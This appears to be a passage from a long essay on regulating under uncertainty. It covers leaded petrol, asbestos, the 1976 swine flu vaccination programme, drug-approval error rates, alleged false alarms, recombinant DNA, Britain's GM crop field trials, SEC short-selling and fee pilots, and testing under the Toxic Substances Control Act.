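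The committee's result was probably accurate for the men it examined. But the study included no children and could not have detected effects that took decades to appear. Kehoe later found lead in people who lived far from traffic and concluded that the body could safely carry a certain amount. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that this amount was far from natural, and that typical Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured lead in the baby teeth of Massachusetts schoolchildren. The children with the most lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least, after the researchers adjusted for differences between their families.

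By then the United States had begun to phase out leaded petrol, at first largely because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet limits on other pollutants. The country banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and the European Union followed in 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021, 96 years after the conference.

Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. They had to reconstruct childhood exposure before the 1970s from petrol sales, so the total is rough, but a loss this large is believable given how far blood lead fell. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the benefits of a sharp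 cut in the lead in petrol at roughly ten times the costs. If the ratio had been similar in 1925, a 10 per cent chance that Henderson was right would have justified a restriction. A restriction would have cost more then, because refiners had fewer ways to make good petrol without lead, though alcohol blends also prevented knocking.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2013 sequel to a 2001 volume, has a chapter on leaded petrol. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors asked contributors to the first volume when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities did about it.

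Britain took about a century to ban all asbestos after early reports of its harm. *The Precautionary Principle*, a summary by the anti-asbestos campaign group IBAS, says the chapter on asbestos describes early investigators such as Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898. In 1930 Edward Merewether, a government doctor, found scarred lungs in two-thirds of the textile workers he examined who had spent at least 20 years in the trade, and in none who had spent under four. Britain then set dust rules for some factories, but did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

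The most useful estimate of the harm from this delay comes from the Netherlands, because it starts from what people knew at the time. The 2001 volume reports what would have happened if the Dutch had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. In 1965, a link with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, was plausible but unproven. By this estimate, the earlier ban would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved about €19 billion.

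Gee makes a similar comparison for PCBs, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. He puts the cost of cleaning them out of soil at €15 billion between 1971 and 2018. The European chemicals law REACH, which makes companies register substances and supply safety data, costs €2 billion to €4 billion over ten years. By the C/H rule, REACH would pay for itself if it had a 13 to 27 per cent chance of preventing one more case like PCBs. Counting damage to health and wildlife as well would lower the chance required.

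### The 1976 swine flu programme

In January 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught an influenza virus related to the one that had killed about half a million Americans in 1918. Thirteen fell ill, one of whom died, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected as many as 500. Investigators found no sign of it spreading between people anywhere else. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what followed. The next health secretary requested the study to learn lessons for future decisions.

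An advisory committee met on 10 March. Most members seem to have put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not share their estimates. David Sencer, head of the federal Center for Disease Control, then wrote a memorandum calling a pandemic a "strong possibility" and recommending vaccination for the whole country. When David Mathews, the health secretary, asked for the probability, an official told him it was unknown. Mathews wrote to the budget director that projections showed a million American deaths. President Ford announced the programme that month, and Congress provided $135 million.

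*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 European volume, puts the total economic losses from the two previous pandemics in the United States at $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. If the vaccine would have prevented all of such a loss, the programme was worthwhile when the probability of a pandemic was above about 2 per cent for a loss like 1957's, or 3.5 per cent for one like 1968's. If it would have prevented half, the thresholds double to about 4 and 7 per cent. The programme was therefore a reasonable bet for a committee member who privately put the probability at 15 per cent and a doubtful one for a member who put it at 2 per cent, but nobody made the members compare their estimates.

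Reuel Stallones, a member of the committee, later explained its logic as a four-cell table, which Neustadt and Fineberg describe in their closing chapter, *Reflections*. The table crossed whether there was a pandemic with whether there was a programme, and the public's health would suffer avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. This treats C as zero, in which case any probability of a pandemic is high enough to justify a programme. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet did a fuller calculation the same year. With a 10 per cent chance of an epidemic and a cost of about $1 a person, they found that offering the vaccine to everyone was not the best choice, but that limiting it to adults aged 25 and over was worthwhile if more than 59 per cent accepted.

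Vaccination began on 1 October. The programme reached 45 million people in ten weeks, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), an account by two of the officials who ran it. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes death, in vaccinated people. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases, including six deaths, and the government suspended the programme on the 16th. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter. *Transmissibility of swine flu at Fort Dix, 1976* (Lessler, Cummings and colleagues, 2007) calls it a rare example of an influenza virus that passed between people but did not spread widely.

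Later counts were higher. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’* gives about 450 cases of the syndrome, and *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*, an article for clinicians, mentions 25 reported deaths. The US government estimates about one additional case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 volunteers would most likely have had no extra cases. The field trials that summer were the largest ever for an influenza vaccine, but they had little chance of revealing the problem, which officials could detect only by vaccinating a very large number of people.

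The federal government spent over $100 million on the campaign, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits probably cost about $100 million more. Using the total cost of around $225 million would have raised the thresholds from 2 and 3.5 per cent to about 3 and 6 per cent. The campaign also had some benefits, including a national system for monitoring disease and twice the usual rate of vaccination among people at high risk from influenza.

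Russell Alexander, another member of the committee, had suggested that the government make the vaccine, store it, and start injections only if the disease spread. Sencer's staff rejected this because immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travellers might carry the virus across the country sooner. But the two-week deadline in Sencer's memorandum came from the supply of eggs for growing the vaccine and, as Neustadt and Fineberg point out in *Reflections*, applied to manufacturing, not injections. The vaccine accounted for $100 million of a planned $134 million, so a stockpile would have saved only about a quarter of the budget but avoided almost all of the illness and the lawsuits. Alexander was in effect asking for the option value that Arrow and Fisher had described two years earlier. The World Health Organization did recommend waiting, though Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, traces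 that decision to the limits of what its member states could produce.

In 2006, Sencer and Millar still thought it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, but they accepted that the decision to start vaccinating deserved serious debate. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the government was wrong, given what it knew. Ordering the vaccine was probably a good bet, even though it lost. It is harder to defend the government's choice to decide on the injections at the same time, since nothing forced it to.

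### Slower drug approval

When officials hold a product back, nobody can identify the people it would have helped, so economists have to estimate the loss indirectly. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the US Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman used the earlier history of the market to estimate that companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year without the law. They actually introduced about 16. He also tried to measure how much money the law had saved people from wasting on useless drugs. He looked at whether doctors gave up new drugs after trying them, and found little sign that they had often needed to. He concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescription drugs would have.

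His critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. In the 1960s, the number of new drugs for a given amount of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This suggests that regulation caused a substantial part of the American decline, but not all of it.

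Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is weaker. It assumed that doctors could tell from experience whether a drug worked, which Congress had doubted. In its review of drugs approved before the law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective by 1984.

A later change allows a more direct estimate. From 1992, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on the extreme assumption that the faster reviews caused every later withdrawal for safety, they estimated a loss of only about 56,000 years. The finding supports quicker decisions on the same evidence, but it is little help in judging whether the agency should accept less evidence.

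Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting useful ones. Trials usually have to meet a standard under which a useless drug would pass by luck only 2.5 per cent of the time. A stricter standard lets through fewer useless drugs, but it also rejects more useful ones unless the trial recruits more patients. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, while rejecting a useful one leaves them with the disease. Isakov and colleagues put a value on each harm, using a large American study for the severity of each disease. They then multiplied each value by the probability of the error and looked for the trial design with the lowest total expected harm.

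In an earlier version of the paper, the best error rate for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, was 27.9 per cent, about 11 times the usual rate. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, the best rate was about 1.2 per cent, which is stricter than normal practice.

This is the C/H rule in another form. If approving a useless drug does harm A and rejecting a useful one does harm B, approval is better once the probability that the drug works exceeds A/(A + B). If rejecting a useful drug does nine times as much harm as approving a useless one, approval is better once that probability exceeds 10 per cent.

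With an error rate of 27.9 per cent, regulators would still approve many useless drugs. If half of all tested drugs work and trials detect nine in ten of those, about 24 per cent of approved drugs would be useless, compared with about 3 per cent under the usual standard of 2.5 per cent. The calculation behind the 27.9 per cent figure counts only harm to patients, not the money spent on useless drugs or the difficulty of testing a better drug once a poor one is on sale. Both are reasons for a somewhat stricter standard than 27.9 per cent, but probably not for one as strict as 2.5 per cent.

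The FDA has since become more flexible about how it weighs evidence. Its draft guidance of January 2026 covers Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with prior knowledge. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that the agency issued such guidance for medical devices in 2010 but not for drugs. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the first design method in the new document is to match the conventional false-positive rate. That method alone would not loosen the standard for deadlier diseases.

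### How often are alarms false?

Most of the cases in the two European volumes are missed harms. The first volume's editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones, so Hansen and Tickner searched for examples for the second. They collected 88 cases that someone had called a regulatory false alarm, mostly from a few books critical of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. For that evidence, they relied on international scientific reviews where they could, then national reviews, then journal articles.

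| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried its own risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

*The 88 alleged false alarms, counted from Hansen and Tickner's list.*

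The four false alarms were swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and the Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease that led the US government to encourage extra planting in 1971. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved restrictions on a product. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 American products containing it had to carry a warning. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism that caused cancer in rats did not apply to humans. The mistake did fairly little harm because the government required a label instead of banning saccharin.

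Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence shows that critics of regulation had used many bad examples, but not that false alarms are rare. The 32 unsettled cases don't show whether regulation was good or bad. The test also makes it hard to reclassify any of them as false alarms, because science can seldom establish that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, had put only one substance in its category for probable non-carcinogens. If all 32 turned out to be harmless and governments had regulated every one, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36.

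The test also checks only whether a risk exists, whereas the C/H rule requires it to be large and likely enough to justify the cost of acting. A government can overreact to a real risk. Acid rain counts as real because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, but that damage alone doesn't show how much it was worth paying to reduce acid rain. A false alarm can also do harm when no government acts on it. The claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, even though health agencies kept recommending it.

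Hansen and Tickner think the false alarm over irradiation did little harm because better hygiene could also make food safe. But they also cite an estimate that irradiating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year, so hygiene evidently did not prevent all the illness that irradiation could have. Nobody can identify the people who fell ill for lack of irradiation, whereas asbestos victims are known and have medical records and lawyers. Nor can anyone identify the patients who might have taken a drug that no company developed, or the people who die in crashes that self-driving cars might have prevented.

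Hindsight also affects the missed harms. The cases in the European volumes are there because the warnings proved right, and Henderson's prediction would not be famous if leaded petrol had been harmless. Maynard remarked in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the first volume, that nobody can know how often regulators get things right.

An official can therefore learn a good deal from these histories about how large H can be, something about C, and very little about p. Suppose that governments ignored 20 warnings that later proved correct. If there were 40 such warnings in all, the next one has about an even chance of being right, and even an expensive measure may be worth taking. If there were 4,000, the chance is one in 200, and only very cheap measures or very large harms would justify acting on the warning alone. A book about the 20 correct warnings would not show how many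 there were in all. To estimate p, someone would have to record warnings as they are made and follow up every one, including those that are later forgotten.

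## What happened when regulators ordered tests first?

An official with a complete list of past warnings would still know only the average chance that a new one is right. To find out whether a particular product is dangerous, somebody has to investigate it. Governments have sometimes put off a permanent decision while researchers investigated, and a few of these cases are documented well enough to show how much the results mattered.

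### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They call the combined molecule recombinant DNA and usually put it into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies it whenever it divides. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to combine DNA from *E. coli* with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus. SV40 caused cancer in mice and hamsters, and *E. coli* commonly lives in the human intestine. The National Academies' *Safety Regulations* explains that other scientists feared the altered bacteria might infect people and give them cancer. They thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, and Berg put off the experiment.

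By 1974 several laboratories were planning similar work. That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues sent scientific journals a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were worried about a "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a pause would delay worthwhile research. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to oversee a programme of experiments on the hazards.

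Under their proposal, the pause would last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The ways to stop them spreading came first. In February 1975, about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most experiments could go ahead with suitable precautions, although they did not yet know whether the feared harm was real.

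The NIH turned their recommendations into guidelines in 1976. Talbot, an NIH official, describes the system in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory (P1) to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves (P4). For some experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments were prohibited. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, though many companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, none of which reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

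Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH, with Mark Israel, Hardy Chan and others, then tested the original fear directly. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can cause tumours, into a weakened strain of *E. coli*. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. If bacteria could pass on a tumour virus this way, the mice should have caught it. The team worked in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and published the main results in *Science* in March 1979.

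None of the mice caught the virus from the live bacteria. The viral DNA could still infect mice when the team cut it out of the combined molecule and injected it. Some molecules with two copies of the viral DNA could also infect mice by injection, though much less readily than the virus itself. The risk therefore wasn't zero under every condition, and Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon questioned in *Nature* later that year whether the experiments had covered all the risks. But the test gave clear evidence against the route that had worried people most, in which someone swallows the bacteria and catches the virus.

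A test that shows no harm can be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If none of 100 mice falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be about 3 per cent. Rowe and Martin partly made up for this by using large doses and an unusually infectious virus, so their experiment was much more severe than a laboratory accident would be.

The experiments can't have been the main reason for loosening the rules, though, because the NIH had already done most of the loosening. Specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 had agreed that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. The NIH's major revision of the rules in December 1978 lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted some entirely. The NIH did not propose a plan for a risk-assessment programme until April 1979, almost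 five years after Berg and his colleagues had asked for one. Talbot writes that risk experiments supported the changes to the rules "in part". The polyoma results probably mattered more to later revisions, such as the one in January 1980 that moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level of containment.

The experts at Falmouth had good evidence for their judgement, but it came from what they already knew about bacteria and not from the experimental programme. In earlier studies, volunteers had swallowed K-12, and it had usually disappeared from their intestines within days. The experts also knew that a bacterium needs many traits to cause disease, and that a typical experiment added at most one gene to the thousands the bacterium already had.

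Ray Thornton, a former congressman who chaired the NIH's committee from 1980 to 1982, thought the first restrictions were perhaps too severe because the molecular biologists had too little help from immunologists and epidemiologists. If he was right, the easiest way to reduce the uncertainty in 1974 would have been to hold a meeting like the one at Falmouth immediately.

Scientists also learned by doing, in Gans's sense, but in contained laboratories. By 1983 they had made millions of recombinant molecules in thousands of laboratories, and nobody had demonstrated any harm. That record could not yet rule out a cancer that takes 20 years to appear. It was also poor evidence about organisms that people release on purpose, such as bacteria designed to clean up oil spills, because a weakened strain in a sealed cabinet may behave very differently from a hardy one in an oil well. As the National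 Academies pointed out, a species can become a pest in a new place without any genetic engineering. The gypsy moth, which someone brought to Massachusetts in 1869 for an experiment in silk production, still damages forests there.

### Herbicide-tolerant crops

In the late 1990s, seed companies wanted to sell British farmers crops that could survive powerful herbicides. Farmers usually had to kill weeds around the time of sowing, but some came up later, grew under the crop and dropped their seeds. With a tolerant crop, farmers could spray later and kill these too. Insects and birds depend on weeds for food, and wildlife on farmland was already declining. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, worried that the new crops would make the decline worse.

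The UK government and the industry agreed that nobody would grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially until researchers had finished a set of field trials, according to UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004). These trials, called the Farm Scale Evaluations, began in 1999, and protesters kept vandalising them. The trials covered beet, maize and oilseed rape, with separate trials for rape sown in spring and in autumn.

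The researchers divided each field in half and chose at random which half would get the GM crop. Firbank and colleagues (2003), in *An introduction to the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, explain that commercial farmers managed both halves as they would for a normal harvest. The two halves had the same soil, weather and farmer, so these could not explain a consistent difference between them. Firbank and colleagues also point out that the trial tested ways of managing crops, not genetic modification. Chris Pollock, who chaired the steering committee, similarly noted in Walgate's *Mixed results in GM crop trial* that breeders can produce herbicide-tolerant crops without genetic modification.

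The researchers wanted 60 to 75 fields for each crop. They arrived at this number by calculating *statistical power*, the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. The number of fields needed for an 80 per cent chance, at the usual level of significance, is roughly

n = 7.85 × s²/(ln r)²,

where r is the ratio between the two halves that researchers want to detect, and s measures how much that ratio varies from field to field on a logarithmic scale. Suppose s is 1.1, which means that the ratio typically varies by a factor of three. Researchers would then need about 20 fields to detect a doubling or halving of weeds, 58 to detect a 1.5-fold difference, and 191 to detect a 1.25-fold difference.

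The real calculation used data from earlier weed studies and was usually based on detecting a 1.5-fold difference. Perry, Rothery and colleagues (2003), in *Design, analysis and statistical power of the Farm-Scale Evaluations*, concluded that about 60 fields per crop over three years would be enough. The spring crop trials had more than three times as many repetitions as any of 82 comparable ecology experiments.

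Squire, one of the ecologists on the team, recalls in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that opponents attacked the design, often after saying they were not statisticians. He remained convinced that it was the best design for the purpose. Thomas (2003) reported in *GM trials come a cropper* that environmentalists also feared the analysis would miss ecologically important effects. This was a fair concern in principle, since a trial designed to find a 1.5-fold difference can easily miss a smaller one, and statistics alone cannot determine how small a loss of wildlife matters. But the effects turned out to be large. *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks*, a later paper that reused the data, reports that analyses after the trials showed they had more than enough statistical power to detect changes in biodiversity. Vandals destroyed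 some of the data, but too little to change that conclusion.

*Dedicated biomass crops can enhance biodiversity in the arable landscape* lists the final count as 65 fields of beet, 58 of maize, 67 of spring rape and 65 of winter rape. The team published the results for the three spring crops in October 2003. In *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, Heard, Hawes and colleagues (2003) found that weeds in GM beet and rape had between a third and a sixth as much mass at the end of the season as weeds in the conventional halves, and dropped correspondingly fewer seeds. The soil afterwards contained about 20 per cent fewer weed seeds. But weeds in GM maize had 82 per cent more mass late in the season and dropped 87 per cent more seeds, although the researchers could not detect a difference in the number of weed seeds in the soil later.

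The effects reached other wildlife too. There were 24 per cent fewer butterflies along the edges of the GM spring rape, while some insects that feed on dead plants did better in the GM halves. But the choice between beet, maize and rape affected wildlife more than the choice between GM and conventional varieties did. Supporters and opponents of GM crops both claimed vindication, according to CORDIS's *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results*. The headline is rather unfair, since the results were quite conclusive for each crop, even though they did not support a single answer for all GM crops.

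The government did treat the crops differently. On 9 March 2004, the environment secretary, Beckett (2004), told Parliament that Britain would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and rape anywhere in the European Union if they were managed as in the trials. It would agree in principle to the maize if farmers grew it as in the trials, or in another way that did not harm the environment. The company would also have to monitor herbicide use on conventional maize, and submit new evidence if it wanted to renew its European consent after October 2006.

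This last condition addressed the most serious objection to the maize result. On about three-quarters of the maize fields, farmers had sprayed the conventional half with atrazine, a herbicide that few weeds survived. The European Union was about to withdraw atrazine and related chemicals, so GM maize had done better than a way of farming that would soon be illegal. Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee called the comparison invalid and wanted no commercial planting before further trials, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004). The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, called the committee's criticisms of the trials misleading, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society clashes with UK Parliamentary Committee over farm scale GM trials* (2004).

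The research team had meanwhile reanalysed its data. Connor (2004) reported in *Benefits to biodiversity are 'reduced but not eliminated'* that GM maize had two to three times as many weeds, seeds and invertebrates as maize sprayed with atrazine, but only about 1.5 times as many as maize sprayed with other herbicides. Even this smaller advantage was uncertain, because the team could analyse only four fields where the farmer had used no chemical of the atrazine family, and weeds did well in those. ACRE, the government's scientific advisers, accepted in its *Response to the report of the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee* (2004) that the replacements for atrazine might leave as many weeds as the GM system did, and that more information was needed.

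The committee of MPs seems to have been right that the trials could not show that GM maize was better for wildlife than the maize that farmers would soon be growing. But to decide whether to permit the crop, the government needed to know whether GM maize would be worse. Neither the reanalysis nor the advisers' more cautious reading suggested that it would be.

The maize was the only crop that passed the test, but it never reached farmers. On 31 March, three weeks after the decision, Bayer CropScience gave up its plans for it. The company complained that the government had not yet specified its conditions, and that further open-ended delay would make the already five-year-old variety unprofitable, as Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reports. The environment minister, Elliot Morley, replied that the market was always going to decide whether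 GM crops were viable. Many supermarkets had already refused to buy meat from animals fed on GM maize, so the delay was probably not the only reason Bayer withdrew.

The trials also left some questions open. Birds feed across many fields, so a trial on half a field could measure their food but not how many would survive if most farms switched. Repeated planting might also have a larger effect than a single crop. If GM beet reduced the number of seeds in the soil by 20 per cent each time a farmer grew it, and the number did not recover in between, three crops would cut it almost in half. Supporters of the technology argued that farmers could change other practices to compensate. Squire doubted that farmers would do so voluntarily, given how they had adopted earlier herbicides, but the trials could not test this.

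### Short selling

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used a test to decide whether to remove an existing restriction on short selling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back later at a lower price. Regulators have long feared that short sellers can push a falling share price down further. Since 1938, a rule had generally allowed short sales on the exchanges only after the price had moved up, so traders called it the uptick rule. By 2004 the SEC suspected that the rule did little good, but did not want to drop it everywhere at once.

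The commission ranked the companies in the Russell 3000, a large index of American shares, by trading volume on each market and picked every third one. From May 2005 it suspended the price limits on short sales for these companies, nearly 1,000 in all, and kept the limits for the rest. This gave the SEC two very similar groups, although the selection was not strictly random. It could have restored the limits quickly if something had gone wrong.

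Not much went wrong in the pilot. Karl Diether, Kuan-Hui Lee and Ingrid Werner reported in the *Journal of Finance* in 2009 that short selling increased in the pilot shares, but their daily returns and volatility did not change measurably. Among shares on the New York Stock Exchange, they found that trading costs and volatility within the day rose slightly. The SEC's economists had also found little reason to keep the limits, and the commission abolished them for all shares in July 2007.

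A financial crisis began almost immediately. In September 2008, with bank shares collapsing, the SEC temporarily banned short sales of shares in about 800 financial companies. Many investors and politicians blamed the repeal of the uptick rule and demanded that the SEC restore it. In February 2010 the commission voted three to two for a narrower limit. If a share falls 10 per cent or more in a day, then for the rest of that day and the next, short sellers can sell it only above the highest price buyers are offering.

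The new rule is compatible with the pilot's evidence. The pilot had taken place in fairly calm markets, and people mainly feared short selling in a panic. The rule leaves short sellers alone on ordinary days, where the evidence was good, and restricts them in conditions the pilot had hardly covered. The SEC still had no experimental evidence that the new limit would help. Traders had also known which shares were in the pilot, so anyone who hoped for repeal had a reason to behave well while the pilot lasted.

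The commission could have learned much more from the crisis if it had kept the old limits on a few hundred randomly chosen companies as a comparison group. The commission had no such group after July 2007, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the repeal made the collapse in prices worse.

Economists later used the pilot to study other things, from company investment to accounting fraud. If researchers examine 20 unrelated outcomes that the pilot did not affect, and accept a 5 per cent chance of error on each, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one false effect. Davidson Heath, Matthew Ringgenberg, Mehrdad Samadi and Ingrid Werner showed in 2023 that many published findings from the pilot may be false for this reason. The SEC had specified its questions in advance, so its conclusion is more reliable than many of the later ones.

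### When a court stops the experiment

In December 2018 the SEC approved another pilot, this time on stock exchange fees. Many exchanges charge traders who accept an existing offer and pay a rebate to traders who post offers. The SEC suspected that rebates tempted brokers to send customers' orders to the exchange that paid the broker most. It planned to lower the maximum fee from 0.3 to 0.1 cents a share for 730 stocks, ban rebates for another 730, and compare both groups with stocks under the existing rules.

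The New York Stock Exchange and other exchanges sued, and in June 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the pilot in *New York Stock Exchange v. SEC*. The judges held that Congress had not given the commission power to impose costly rules on companies merely to gather data on whether there was a problem worth regulating. The SEC was also legally required to consider whether a rule would burden competition unnecessarily, but it had said it could not know the effects without running the experiment.

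That last point means an agency must estimate a rule's effects to justify it, but cannot get a good estimate without the rule. The court's concern was still reasonable, because the pilot would have cost some exchanges money and an agency with no limits could experiment on companies just out of curiosity. The short-selling pilot had not raised this problem in the same form, since it relaxed a restriction and required nobody to do anything new.

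The ruling interprets the laws that govern the SEC, so it doesn't forbid all regulatory experiments, and Congress could authorise them. But it seems to have made testing a rule on some stocks harder than applying it to most of them. In September 2024 the SEC adopted a maximum fee of 0.1 cents a share for most stocks, the same limit it had not been allowed to test on 730 of them.

### What makes a test useful

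A regulator needs to measure something that responds within the time available. Weeds respond to a herbicide within a season, and share prices respond within minutes, but the 1925 study of leaded petrol was too short to detect gradual harm. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign instead of the harm itself, as the British ecologists did when they counted the seeds that birds eat. This is sensible if they already know how the sign is connected to the harm.

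The test also needs a comparison group, as Campbell argued for social programmes, and that group has to represent the alternative people will face once the decision takes effect. The British and American tests did not fully meet this requirement, because British farmers were about to lose atrazine and American markets did not stay calm. The ecologists could have set aside a third strip in some fields for maize without atrazine. This would have been more expensive, but probably worth the money, given the dispute that followed.

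Exposure should be small and contained, so that a bad result does little damage. The polyoma experiment came closest, since the bacteria never left a sealed laboratory. Maize was also fairly safe to try outdoors, because it has no wild relatives in Britain and stray plants rarely survive the winter. Oilseed rape was harder to contain because its seeds can persist for more than ten years. In 2003 the government asked farmers not to sow rape on former trial fields, since researchers could not guarantee that the next crop would be pure enough. Keeping a test small and contained also limits what a regulator can learn. A small trial will usually miss a side effect as rare as the nerve disorder that followed the swine flu vaccine, and it can't show what happens when everyone adopts a product at once.

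Finally, somebody must be able to act on the result, and at least one possible result must change what they do. The SEC could suspend its own rule, study the effects and repeal it. Britain could vote against GM beet in Europe but could not decide alone for the whole European Union. The authority must also be able to grant permission within a reasonable time. If a company cannot tell when a good result will lead to permission, or what further conditions will follow, it has less reason to test its product.

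## Who has to produce the evidence, and why is it often missing?

The British field trials depended on the seed companies agreeing to wait. Regulators are often in a weaker position. The company that makes a product usually knows the most about it and is best placed to test it, so regulators learn only what they can persuade or force the company to find out.

### A circular rule for chemicals

The US Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 so that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could collect information about chemicals and control the dangerous ones. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the agency began its reviews in 1979, and the Act did not require anyone to test them. The EPA could order tests only if it found that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and a lot of it might reach people or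 the environment. The agency also had to show that there were not enough data to judge the chemical's effects and that testing was necessary.

Officials needed evidence of risk before they could require tests, but they usually needed the tests to get that evidence. EDF, an environmental campaign group, called this a "Catch-22" for new chemicals. In principle, officials could use evidence of exposure instead, since it did not depend on knowing whether the chemical was toxic. But the EPA also knew little about how companies used most chemicals or who came into contact with them.

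By 2005 the EPA had ordered tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. That is fewer than eight a year. Most of the 62,000 probably didn't need urgent testing, but at that pace, testing just the 2,863 that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year would have taken over 350 years. When the EPA checked the public data on those 2,863 chemicals in 1998, only 7 per cent had results for all six basic measures needed for a first screening, and 43 per cent had none.

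Part of the trouble was that the EPA had to write a formal rule before it could compel a test. GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a 2013 report with the same main title, found that finishing such a rule could take three to five years, and that companies then needed another two or more to carry it out. The EPA got more data by asking companies for it. It negotiated agreements to test about 60 chemicals, and in the late 1990s companies began to supply basic data voluntarily on about 2,800 high-volume chemicals, though they did not agree to do so for another 300.

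Even with data, the EPA had to prove an unreasonable risk before it could restrict a chemical already on sale. It had done this for only five chemicals or groups of chemicals by 2005. GAO later told Congress that a federal appeals court had struck down the EPA's 1989 rule phasing out most uses of asbestos after two years, for lack of "substantial evidence".

For new chemicals, a company had to notify the EPA 90 days before starting production and hand over any test results it had, but it did not have to run any tests. Most companies ran none, so the EPA estimated toxicity with computer models that compared the new molecule with similar ones. When officials did ask for tests, companies often withdrew their notices instead. They withdrew more than 1,600, some after learning that the EPA was planning controls. An official told GAO that the companies may have doubted they would recover the cost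 of testing. Some of those chemicals were presumably harmless and useful, so a duty to test can also keep good products off the market.

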